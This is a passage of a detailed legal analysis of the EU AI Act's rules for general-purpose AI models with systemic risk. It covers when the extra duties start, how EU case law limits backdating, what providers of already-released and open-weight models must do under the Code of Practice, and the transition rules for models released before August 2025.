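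The Commission still has the better case. Paragraph 1 refers to a model "presenting systemic risks" before the Commission has acted. Recital 113, as Mishcon de Reya reproduce it, similarly describes a model that already "meets the requirements" when the Commission finds out. The word "may" can mean that the Commission chooses whether to issue a formal decision. On that reading, the decision is useful for the public list and for enforcement, but the duties do not depend on it.

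The provider's reading would also perversely favour companies that did not notify the Commission. A company that notified the Commission and accepted the classification would have to meet the extra duties at once, while one that kept quiet would not have to meet them until someone caught it.

### What Article 52 leaves open

Article 52 sets no start date for the extra duties, so the Commission has had to infer one. It also provides no grace period, whereas the Digital Services Act gives a newly designated platform four months before its additional duties apply, and the Digital Markets Act gives a gatekeeper six. Since the legislature included grace periods in those laws but not here, a court would probably hesitate to add one. A provider whose model the Commission designates on the criteria therefore owes a full set of evaluations, risk assessments and security measures on the day it learns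 of the designation.

A provider cannot meet all these duties in a day. In the Guidelines, the European Commission promised "particular consideration" to companies that had not yet released a model with systemic risk when Chapter V began to apply in August 2025 and that expected difficulties. It made no similar promise to providers whose models it designates later. It could still give them time in practice by warning them well before the decision or by waiting to enforce the duties.

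It is also unclear whether the duties can start before release. The Commission interprets the Act to mean that they start when the model meets the test, which a large model often does during training. It expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, including development. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models still in development, so a provider could argue that the duties begin at release. For a model already on the market, the dispute affects only the months before its release.

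The Commission's approach is harder to justify when it *accepts* a provider's arguments against classification. The duties then end when the Commission informs the provider, as though the decision had changed the model's status. But the provider argued that the model should never have been in the class. If a rejection confirms that the model was in the class all along, then by the same logic an acceptance should confirm that it never was. A provider that ran no evaluations while it waited could therefore argue, once its arguments were accepted, that it had broken no duty. The Commission could reply that the presumption applied until the provider rebutted it, and that a provider should not be able to skip its duties in the hope that its arguments will succeed.

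### Two models released on the same day

Two hypothetical companies each release a model in the EU on 15 January 2026, too late for the transition rule that covers models released before 2 August 2025. The first trained Model A with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and counted its training compute correctly. The second trained Model B with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and never notified the Commission, although the model has frontier capabilities. Model B was already in training on 2 August 2025, so the Commission expected a notification within two weeks, by 16 August.

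In October 2026, an error by each model contributes to someone's death, which the Commission's Guidelines treat as a serious incident. On 15 March 2027, the Commission informs both companies that it has designated their models. It designates Model A under the criteria, because the model is close to the frontier and has become very popular, and Model B because its provider failed to notify the Commission.

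| Period | Model A: duties and exposure | Model B: duties and exposure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, from the 15th | Ordinary duties only | Ordinary and extra duties; the notification is already five months late |
| February to July 2026 | Ordinary duties only; the Commission cannot yet impose fines | Ordinary and extra duties; the provider is in breach if it does not evaluate the model, manage its risks and secure it, but the Commission cannot yet impose fines |
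| August and September 2026 | Ordinary duties only; from 2 August the Commission can fine the provider for breaking them | All duties; from 2 August the Commission can fine the provider for breaking any of them, including the duty to notify |
| October 2026 | No duty under Article 55 to report the death | The provider must report the death without undue delay, and a failure to do so is a further breach |
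| November 2026 to February 2027 | Ordinary duties only, with the same exposure as before | All duties, with exposure for every breach that continues |
| March 2027 | Extra duties start on the 15th; the provider is exposed only for what it fails to do from then on | The duties stay the same; the decision records that the provider has owed the extra ones since at least the release |

Although both companies receive the same letter on the same day, the second has 424 days of extra duties that it may not have met, and the first has none. Of those 424 days, 225 fall after the Commission gained the power to fine, so the second company could be fined whether or not fines can cover the period before August 2026.

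The backdated start matters most for a company that did no safety work. A careful developer might have tested the model for dangerous capabilities, protected the weights and reported the death without realising that the Act required these steps. That company would have broken the duty to notify but perhaps few of the others.

For a very capable model below the compute threshold, such as Model A, the Commission's choice between its two powers also affects when the extra duties begin. Suppose tests showed that Model A matched the best models on the market when it was released. It would then have met point (a) from the start, despite its modest compute, and under the Guidelines' general rule the extra duties would date from January 2026. By designating Model A on the criteria instead, the Commission avoids having to prove that the model met point (a) at release and spares the provider 14 months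 of possible breaches.

### How EU law limits retroactive rules

A provider that faces duties from an earlier date will probably object that they are retroactive. EU courts would then ask whether the situation was already complete when the new rule or decision took effect.

The leading judgment on backdating is the Court of Justice's *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1979). In March 1973, a German company took Yugoslav wine out of a customs warehouse. The Commission had just extended a system of charges, meant to offset currency movements, to cover such wine. The regulation applied from 26 February, but the Official Journal containing it was not available until 12 March. The Court ruled that legal certainty generally prevents a measure from taking effect before it is published, but that an exception may be made if the measure's purpose requires it and the authorities respect the legitimate expectations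 of those affected.

The wine regulation passed both parts of the test. Charges meant to offset a currency movement work fully only if they start with the movement, and traders in that market had to expect new charges during a currency crisis. The Commission had also taken steps to tell the industries concerned about the new amounts on the day from which they applied. The backdating covered only two weeks. In the same judgment, the Court called it a fundamental principle that a public measure cannot apply to people before they have had the opportunity to learn of it.

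The rule is much more permissive when a situation is still going on. In *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015), the Court held that a new rule does not apply to situations that have "become definitive under the old law", but does apply to their future effects. Legislators can depart from this with special provisions on timing.

In *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002), a ban on discrimination took effect after a foreign-language assistant's fixed-term contract had begun. The Court held that applying the ban to the rest of the contract was not retroactive, because the contract had not yet ended.

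A court sometimes has to apply old rules to one part of an arrangement and new rules to the rest. Denmark paid its state railway company under contracts that began before a new EU regulation on public transport took effect on 3 December 2009. Rigamonti (2015) explains in *Case C-303/13 P European Commission v Jørgen Andersen* that the Court applied the old regulation to payments made before that date and the new one to later payments, subject to its transitional provisions.

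Facts from before a rule takes effect can still matter to how it applies afterwards. Dermod O'Brien was a part-time judge in England from 1978 to 2005, but an EU directive on equal treatment of part-time workers became binding in the UK only in April 2000. Reed (2017), writing for the UK Supreme Court in *O'Brien v Ministry of Justice*, described the government's argument that the judge's lack of pension rights for the first 22 years was already fixed. The Court of Justice disagreed in its 2018 ruling, also titled *O'Brien v Ministry of Justice*, and held that the pension calculation had to include those years.

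Legitimate expectations give only limited protection against such changes. Advocate General Bobek (2018), in *E.B. v Versicherungsanstalt öffentlich Bediensteter BVA*, cited settled case law that such expectations cannot generally stop a new rule from applying to the future effects of an earlier situation. A company has no legal right to expect that the rules for its product will never change, but it has a better claim if an authority gave it precise assurances.

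### Applying the doctrine to Model A

The designation of Model A is not retroactive, because the new duties cover the model's continued supply. The company released the model in January 2026 but still supplies it in March 2027, much as the language assistant's contract was still running. The rule is also not new, because the Commission's power to designate models was already in force when the company released Model A.

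The designation does not turn anything the company did before 15 March 2027 into a breach. The company did not have to evaluate the model in 2026, and it probably does not have to report the October death, since the incident ended before the duty to report began. But it has to assess the model's risks from March onward, and it could hardly do so properly while ignoring a death to which the model had contributed. Earlier facts can count towards a later duty, as O'Brien's years of service did.

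The Commission would almost certainly fail if it tried to start Model A's extra duties in January 2026. Article 51(1)(b) requires a decision first, and the company could not have known of a decision that had not yet been made. The exception that the Court of Justice allowed in *Racke* would not help the Commission. That case concerned a charge, which a customs office can collect afterwards. A company cannot go back and test a model before its release, so backdating the duties would put it in breach without protecting anyone.

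### Applying the doctrine to Model B

On the Commission's reading, Model B raises no retroactivity problem either, though its duties reach back much further. The threshold, the duty to notify and the extra duties all applied before the model's release. The Commission acts in March 2027, but for 2026 it applies the law that was in force that year, which the provider could have read at the time.

State aid law, which controls government subsidies to companies, offers a rough parallel because it requires governments to notify the Commission of new aid. Rigamonti's account of the Danish case cites an earlier judgment in which the Court held that a state that failed to notify an aid scheme could not reasonably expect the Commission to assess it under the rules in force when the scheme was adopted. That judgment concerned a choice between old and new rules, which does not arise for Model B, but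 it suggests that EU courts are reluctant to protect someone who relies on a position that notification would have revealed.

The provider's best argument is that designation under Article 52(1) *creates* the status. The Commission would then be backdating its decision by 14 months, far longer than the two weeks in *Racke*. The Commission could reply that backdating is necessary to achieve the Act's purpose, because providers would otherwise benefit from failing to notify. But the same objection applies as for Model A, since nobody can now carry out the missed assessments. A court that accepted the provider's reading would probably apply the extra duties only from March 2027. The provider would still be in breach of the duty to notify, which Article 52(1) imposes without any designation.

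### Duties that the provider did not know about

Backdating can look unfair even if it is formally lawful, because a provider cannot have assessed risks that it did not know it had to assess. Some of the missed work also had to happen at a particular time, such as testing before an update or reporting an incident while others could still learn from it. If Model B's weights had been public since January 2026 and the model was designated 14 months later, it would be too late for its provider to add safeguards before other people copied the weights.

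The Commission can answer that the provider should have known. According to Mishcon de Reya's text of Recital 112, developers plan large training runs in advance. The Commission's Guidelines also ask them to estimate and monitor their compute. The Guidelines are not binding, but the duty to notify is, and a provider can hardly meet it without tracking its compute.

This answer is convincing for Model B, whose training compute was estimated at 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. The Commission tolerates an error of up to 30% in the estimate, but even if the true figure were 30% lower, it would be 1.4 × 10^25, still above the threshold. A company that spent so much on training without checking a published threshold was at least careless.

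For Model A, the Commission needs a different answer, because a correct count would have put the model below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate models on the criteria was public, so the provider could not assume that Model A would stay an ordinary model. But it could not predict the decision either, because the Commission weighs all the criteria together and some of them, such as user numbers, change after release. The public power to designate is a good reason to make the provider comply from March 2027 onward, but not to blame it for not having complied earlier.

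The Commission's answer is much weaker for a model just above the threshold. Suppose a company estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP by a method that the Guidelines allow, documented its assumptions and released the model. The Commission later calculates 1.1 × 10^25 from the same records. The company monitored its compute as asked, and the true figure was within the permitted margin of error. On the Guidelines' wording, the extra duties still apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The company could fairly reply that it relied on the Commission's own method, though the margin concerns the accuracy of estimates and does not expressly delay the duties.

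A provider cannot learn from monitoring compute that a model far below the threshold has frontier capabilities, and may discover them only after the model's release. Yet under the Guidelines' general rule, such a model has been in the systemic-risk class since it first had those capabilities, and its provider has owed the extra duties since then.

That provider has a good argument based on legitimate expectations. The Commission says in its FAQ that it does not expect such providers to comply before a designation, which is close to a precise assurance. The Commission might respond that an FAQ cannot change the Act, but it would then be asking a court to hold a company liable for following official advice. The Commission can avoid the dispute by designating such a model on the criteria, so that the duties start on the day the provider learns of them.

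## What must the provider do for a model already in use?

When a released model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider must meet all four duties in Article 55 from the start date, while customers continue to use the model. The provider can do much of this work equally well before or after release. Some measures, such as filtering the training data, had to be taken before release, so the provider needs substitutes for them. How well these substitutes work depends mostly on whether the provider still controls the model's weights.

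Article 55 describes the duties in a few lines. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains in much more detail how a provider can meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which providers can sign voluntarily. A company that offers its model only through its own website and API can follow most of the chapter after release.

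### Evaluation

Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. Under the Code, evaluators should give the model the tools and supporting software that people will probably use with it, and try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. After release, the provider can copy its customers' actual setups instead of guessing. It may have to test several versions, because the Code's definition of a model covers the most advanced versions, those with few safeguards and those in wide use.

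The provider should have run light tests during training and a full set before release, when a bad result could still have stopped the launch. It can test earlier stages of the model only if it saved copies of them. It can also test the versions it now offers and use the results to decide whether to keep offering them unchanged.

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. They also suggest a public call, open for another 20 business days, to find the independent outside evaluators the provider needs. A provider that has started neither step and does one after the other needs about eight weeks. If it finds no qualified evaluators, it can go ahead without them but must treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty.

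The provider can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment. The newer model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks or show any sign of greater risk. This exemption could suit a model that the Commission designates mainly for its popularity. However, the provider must know the reference model's inner details, so a company with only one model may have nothing to compare it with.

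### Assessing and reducing risks

Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's use as well as from its development and release, so the duty makes sense for a model already on the market. A provider that follows the Code must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing control of the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
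- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider then decides whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

A provider that controls access can still filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or limit some functions to vetted customers. Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as a typical way to reduce the risk of biological misuse. But excluding dangerous material from the training data would require training the model again. Filters and refusals are a weaker substitute, because the model still has the ability they block.

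Providers that sign the Code agree to continue offering a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. A provider whose model has just been classified has not yet made that finding, so the commitment, read literally, would require it to suspend the service until it has finished testing. But the Code also states that measures should be proportionate to the risk, so the provider could reasonably keep offering the model while it tests, unless early results or past incidents point to serious danger. It should at least run quick automated tests within days.

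The provider may also have to delay later updates. If a change seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model safe, as adding major abilities would, the provider must complete a new full assessment before releasing it. This should not delay an urgent safety fix, since a new filter rarely makes a model more dangerous.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines for a first report:

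| Incident | Deadline after the provider learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The provider updates its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

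A newly classified provider can't recreate records it never kept, even if it can open a reporting channel in a day. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about an incident is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten before the provider hears of the incident. The provider should therefore stop deleting relevant logs at once, as far as data-protection law allows. It can fill some gaps by asking customers for records and searching news reports and incident databases.

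The deadlines start when the provider learns of its model's involvement, so it can be unclear whether the provider must report an incident that happened before designation. Suppose Model A contributed to the death in October 2026, before it was designated, but the company behind it learns this only in April 2027, after the designation. Under the Code's wording, the company then has ten days to report. It could object that it had no duty to report when the death happened, but reporting is safer, especially as the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

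### Security

Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider can still do nearly all of this for a closed model that is already in use. The Code's measures include encrypting the weights, recording every device that stores them, limiting access to them and checking the backgrounds of staff who have that access. At a minimum, the provider must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

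These measures don't help if someone stole the weights before the provider introduced them. The provider can search its access records for signs of theft. If it finds any, it should assess the model's risks as though the weights were public.

The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. Thieves would gain little from stealing the less capable model. This could exempt many of the models that the Commission might designate for their reach, since they would often be some way behind the most capable models. Article 55 itself contains no such exception, but the "adequate" protection it requires may be minimal for a model like that.

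### Extra time

Neither Article 52 nor Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers a grace period after designation. Paragraph 113 of the European Commission's Guidelines provides leniency for companies new to the systemic-risk class, but it is meant to help them get new models to market on time, so it is a poor fit for a company whose model is already released.

The European Commission also promised in its FAQ to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not fulfil every commitment immediately. That promise covered only the first year and ended on 2 August 2026.

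A provider designated now has to rely on the AI Office's general approach, which the Guidelines call "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". The Commission plans to take into account that few outside evaluators exist and that their methods may be inconsistent. It may also reduce a fine if the provider has carried out commitments in the Code. The Commission can't suspend the duty, but it can choose not to penalise a short delay, so the provider should contact the AI Office at once with a plan that includes dates.

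### The Code's deadlines

Signatories write two main documents. The *Safety and Security Framework* is the company's general policy for managing systemic risks, and the *Model Report* explains one model's risks and why the company considers them acceptable. Samwald and colleagues tied the deadlines for both to the model's release.

| Step | Deadline in the Code | Does it work for a model already released? |
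|---|---|---|
| Approve the Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Only the first part, and only if the provider notifies |
| Send the Framework to the AI Office | Within five business days of approving it | Yes |
| Carry out a full risk assessment | Before release, and again if there is good reason to doubt the earlier conclusion | Not for the first assessment |
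| Send the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith and receives an interim report | No |
| Update the Model Report | Within a reasonable time of learning of a problem, or before releasing a change that requires an update | Only once a first report exists |
| Review the Model Report regularly | At least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | Yes, after the first report |

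The deadlines work best when the provider's own further training takes a model over the compute threshold. The provider notifies the Commission when it plans the training, approves its Framework within four weeks and can finish the Model Report before releasing the update. Although the model has already been released once, treating the update as the relevant release fits the Code's rule on changes to a model.

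The Code's deadlines fit worst when the Commission designates a model on the criteria. The provider does not notify the Commission, so the four-week period never starts, and the other deadlines passed when the provider released the model. The Code has no separate timetable for this case. The closest provision covers a signatory that did less work on a model because the model was similarly safe to another one. If that comparison stops being valid, the signatory has six months to find a new reference model or complete the work it skipped.

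A designated provider could cite those six months as evidence that a full assessment takes time, but the comparison is imperfect because that signatory has already done part of the work and has a Framework in place. Allowing four weeks from designation for the Framework and about two months for the first Model Report would be easier to defend. For Model A, designated on 15 March 2027, the Framework would be due on 12 April and the Model Report in mid-May. These dates are only a reasonable adaptation of the Code, and the duties in the Act would still apply from 15 March.

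The Framework must also name the people responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sorts their responsibilities into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and provides a checklist for assigning them. A small company may have to create some of these roles, though the Code allows it a simpler arrangement.

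### Providers that have not signed

The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must still show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2). According to the Guidelines, such a provider should report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with the Code's one by one. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

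The Guidelines set no deadline for this report after a designation. A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to follow the Code's awkward timetable, but it has to justify the timetable it chooses.

Providers can also sign before they need to. The Guidelines confirm that a provider may adopt the commitments for models with systemic risk even if none of its own models have it. A company whose model is growing quickly could write its Framework and test the model in advance, so that most of the required work is done if the model is designated.

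### The end of the open-source exemptions

An open-source developer has more new duties to meet than other providers, because its exemptions end when its model is classified as posing systemic risk. Under Article 53(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, it must now write documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model.

In *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues (2025) recommend the form in the Code's transparency chapter. It covers the model's design, distribution, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. They suggest building on model cards, the short descriptions that many developers already publish with their models, and point to free testing tools such as Inspect and LM Evaluation Harness. A developer that never recorded the energy used in training will have to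 estimate it.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing its model on the market. A provider whose model is already on the market cannot meet that deadline, so the sensible reading is that it must appoint one as soon as the exemption in Article 54(6) ends.

Finding a representative may be hard. The representative must verify that the provider has written the documentation and fulfilled its duties under Articles 53 and 55. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A newly designated provider will probably not have finished its documentation or risk assessment, so on a literal reading a representative would have to resign soon after accepting. A careful representative will want to see a plan for finishing this work that the provider has discussed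 with the AI Office.

The developer no longer needs a licence that qualifies for the exemptions, so it can impose stricter conditions on later versions. But people who downloaded the earlier version under a permissive licence will usually keep their rights to it.

### When the weights are public

If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep a copy, change it and pass it on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models.

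Most of the measures available to a closed provider therefore reach only the service that the developer runs.

| Measure | On the developer's own service | On copies that others run |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Yes | Yes, because testers can use the same weights |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Only if the operator installs the filter and leaves it on |
| Limit access to vetted users | Yes | No |
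| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Only if the operator adopts the new version and does not undo the training |
| Monitor use | Yes, through logs | Only indirectly, for example through public forums, code repositories and known malware |
| Report incidents | Yes | Only those that the developer hears about |

The developer can test the model thoroughly, and should include modified copies. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when it is done without bad intent and with ordinary data. Testing only the official version, with its refusals intact, would miss the weakened safeguards.

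They also note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This helps the developer decide which attackers to consider. It also suggests that many ordinary users reach a very large model through a hosting company. The developer could ask the main hosts to adopt a safer version, install filters and pass on incident reports. The hosts can refuse, but persuading a few may protect more people than publishing a warning.

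For copies in private hands, the developer can publish a safer version, free filtering software and clear instructions about known dangers. It can also reward people who report flaws and make it easy to report harm. Under the Code, its security commitment for a set of weights ends once it publishes them, but an unreleased improved version still needs protection.

The developer could also remove the weights from its official page. This would make the model a little harder to find, but it might push users towards altered, unofficial copies. Tse and colleagues add that defenders use open models to find vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. Removal makes most sense soon after release, when few copies exist.

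### Are the duties partly impossible?

An open-weight developer could object that it can't reduce a risk in copies it doesn't control, and that the law should not demand the impossible. Researchers mainly respond by proposing that developers do more before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the Code as encouraging pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because misuse of open models is hard to monitor after release. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for models whose weights a developer plans to publish.

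This advice is good for a developer that knows its next model will have systemic risk, but it comes too late for a model that entered the class after its release. If the Commission designated the open version of ESM3, as Qureshi and colleagues propose, the developer could restrict new downloads from its own page but not the copies already in circulation.

The Commission says in its FAQ that providers of models with systemic risk must meet all the duties, whether or not the model is open-source. It does not explain how they should meet them for copies they can't reach. But the Guidelines call for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", and the Code tells signatories to choose safeguards that take into account how they distribute the model. Both leave room to judge a provider by what it can still do after release.

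Article 55 supports that approach. A developer can evaluate a published model, assess its risks and report the incidents it learns of. The duty to "mitigate" systemic risks is harder to meet, but it requires the developer to reduce those risks, not remove them. A developer that tests thoroughly, warns users, works with hosts and protects its own service has a good argument that it has complied, even if some dangerous copies remain.

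The argument is weaker if the developer could see the danger before it published the weights. Model A's developer was free to publish when it did, but the developer of Model B, which took twice the threshold compute to train, already owed the duties at release and can hardly rely on an impossibility it created.

The hardest case is a published model whose risks remain unacceptable after the developer has done everything it can to reduce them. The Code then requires a signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", but copies will remain in use regardless. Neither the Code nor the Guidelines settle whether a failed recall breaks the commitment.

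### Companies that built products on the model

Classification puts the Article 55 duties on the model's provider, not on the companies that use the model in their products. A translation service built on Model A can stay on the market after 15 March 2027. The model's new status does not make the service a "high-risk" system, because that label depends on what the service does.

The provider might still change the service by adding filters, blocking some uses, asking customers for identification or withdrawing an old version. A refusal added to prevent biological misuse could break a product for legitimate laboratories. Chapter V gives customers no right to advance notice of such changes, so a company that depends on one model should put notice periods in its contract and test a replacement. A company that runs its own copy of an open model can keep using the old version, but it will get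 safety fixes only if it installs them.

When an open-source model is classified as posing systemic risk, its customers become entitled to documentation about its capabilities, limits and technical requirements, which they may need to meet their own duties under the Act. Under Article 89(2), a company that builds on a model can also send the AI Office a reasoned complaint if it believes the provider is breaking the rules.

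Companies that have heavily modified the model need to check whether they count as providers themselves. If nobody outside the original developer knows or can estimate the model's training compute, the Guidelines set a fixed limit on the compute used for a modification, above which the modifier normally becomes a provider. Classification raises this limit a hundredfold, to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Oddly, a company that uses 10^23 FLOP to modify the model would therefore normally become a provider if it did so before the classification, but not afterwards.

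Modifications above the higher limit are rare, but a backdated classification could affect one. If a company had modified Model B that heavily in 2026, it might learn in March 2027 that it had been the provider of a model with systemic risk since the previous year. It could fairly reply that it had no way of knowing, because Model B's developer had not told anyone. Model A was still an ordinary model in 2026, so its later designation should not change the status of a model that another company had already made from it.

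A developer might react to classification by clearly excluding the EU from the licence for its next model. If a company then obtains that model outside the EU and builds it into a product for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider under the Guidelines. If the model has systemic risk, the company would have to fulfil the Article 55 duties itself, even though it did not train the model and may know little about it.

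## How are models released before 2 August 2025 treated?

Providers that first released a model in the EU before 2 August 2025 have two extra years to meet their duties for it. Under Article 111(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply with the obligations" in the Act by 2 August 2027. The delay covers both the ordinary duties and the extra ones for models with systemic risk, so they do not yet have to provide even a training summary for an older model.

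The delay applies only to models first released in the EU before 2 August 2025. It does not cover a model launched in the United States in June 2025 and in the EU that September, or one first released in the EU on 2 August itself.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this rule. Its official text on EUR-Lex replaces Article 111(2) and adds Article 111(4) but does not amend paragraph 3. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows the same wording for paragraph 3 as before.

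The delay for older models does not cover products built on them. The new paragraph 4 gave providers of older AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable as machine-made. A company that runs a chatbot on a 2024 model therefore already has that duty, although the duties for the model itself do not start until August 2027.

### Steady progress or a result by the deadline?

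The phrase "take the necessary steps" could mean that providers must make steady progress from August 2025, so a provider that had done nothing by the end of 2026 would already be in breach. It could also mean that effort is enough. A provider that had tried hard would then comply even if half its evaluations were unfinished on 2 August 2027.

The European Commission states in its General FAQ that providers of models released before 2 August 2025 "must comply" by 2 August 2027, and adds in a separate FAQ that these models "only need to be compliant" from that date. It therefore adopts neither reading. Its position seems right because the Act sets no milestones for measuring earlier progress, and a duty to comply by a date requires more than trying to comply.

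The wording of Article 111(1) gives the lenient reading some support. It says that certain large public IT systems "shall be brought into compliance" by a deadline, which plainly requires a result, whereas the drafters chose softer wording for models. But paragraph 4 uses the same softer wording, and the Commission described that paragraph simply as a transition period when proposing it.

Finding outside evaluators and testing a model can take eight weeks under the Code of Practice, so a provider that starts after 7 June 2027 may miss the deadline. A provider that also has newer models has less to do, because it can extend its existing copyright policy and some of its risk governance to the older model.

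The grace period for older models lasts until August 2027, and the European Commission cannot fine a provider for missing a duty that does not yet bind it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives the same timetable, with enforcement from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge found some ambiguity in the Guidelines about enforcement dates and older models. In the Guidelines, the Commission wrote that it would enforce "all obligations" with fines from 2 August 2026, and did not repeat the exception for older models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reported that the grace period was over, which is not yet true for older models.

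### Can the Commission designate an older model before August 2027?

One sentence in the European Commission's FAQ suggests that the Commission cannot designate models released before 2 August 2025 as posing systemic risk until 2 August 2027. The Commission writes that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models, and it could hardly designate a model under a law that did not yet apply to that model.

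The Act itself, however, suggests that the European Commission can already designate older models. Chapter V, which contains the power to designate, has applied since 2 August 2025, and Article 111(3) postpones only the obligations of older models' providers. By contrast, under Article 111(2), the Act "shall apply" to operators of older high-risk systems "only if" those systems change significantly. The drafters could have excluded older models in the same way but did not. In paragraph 107 of its Guidelines, the Commission also dates its power to designate from 2 August 2025, with no exception for older models. The sentence in the FAQ is probably shorthand.

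The effect of such a designation is harder to determine. In paragraph 46 of the Guidelines, the Commission states that the extra duties start when it informs the provider, again with no exception. One practical argument for applying this to older models is that it would be odd for the Commission to find that a model poses systemic risk and then wait a year for anyone to assess it. Recital 97, quoted in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

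On the other reading, the designation takes effect but the duties do not apply until 2 August 2027. This reading fits the text better, because Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" and makes no exception for Article 55. The sentence from Recital 97 follows a passage on internal use, so it seems mainly intended to prevent a company from escaping the duties by keeping a dangerous model in-house. EU courts also let legislators write special rules on timing, and Article 111(3) is such a rule.

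The immediate reading would also have a strange result. A company that released a frontier model in 2024 after training it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has until August 2027 to comply, even though the model meets the test without a Commission decision. A company whose weaker model the Commission designated as "equivalent" in 2026 would have to comply sooner.

The extra duties for an older model therefore probably start on the ordinary date or on 2 August 2027, whichever is later. If the Commission discovers in 2029 that a 2024 model was above the compute threshold all along, it could backdate the duties to August 2027 but no earlier. No court has ruled on these questions.

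An early designation would still be useful. If the Commission designated DeepSeek's V3 in January 2027, DeepSeek would have about seven months to prepare before the extra duties applied, which is longer than the grace periods in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Companies that had built products on V3 would also get advance notice from the public list. DeepSeek could ask for a reassessment before the duties applied, because Article 52(5) allows one after six months.

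### When must the provider of an older model notify?

Notification is one of the obligations in the Act, so the same two-year delay should cover it. Article 111(3) does not distinguish between easy and hard obligations, so the delay should apply even though notification requires only a short form and the European Commission calls it "straightforward" in its FAQ.

The European Commission seems to agree. In its Guidelines, it asked providers to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025, but only about models they intended to release after that date. So until August 2027, the Commission can hardly designate an older model for failure to notify, and would have to use the Annex XIII criteria instead.

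The notification deadline is slightly unclear. The words "by 2 August 2027" suggest that the notification must arrive by that date. A provider could argue that its duty only begins then and that it has two more weeks, until 16 August, but waiting would risk a fine to gain those two weeks.

Providers that want to contest classification have a good reason to notify months before the deadline. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's arguments, so a company that notifies on the last day for an ageing model like GPT-4 must carry out evaluations and report incidents until the Commission agrees with it. A company that notifies in January 2027 may get a decision before the duties begin.

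### Updated versions of older models

The delay also covers versions that did not exist in August 2025. In paragraph 109 of its Guidelines, the European Commission applies the delay to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", which includes the provider's later training on the same pre-training run. In its FAQ, the Commission accepts that the delay may still apply to a "release" made now, even if the provider markets it as a new model.

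The law firm Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) is a little more cautious. It finds that the Guidelines "lend weight to an argument" that an updated model keeps the delay, and that a new large pre-training run would end it.

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it in the EU in May 2025. In 2026 it uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and sells the result under a new name. The total is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the compute threshold, and almost 80% of it was used after Chapter V began to apply. On the Commission's reading, the company still does not have to comply with Chapter V for this model until August 2027.

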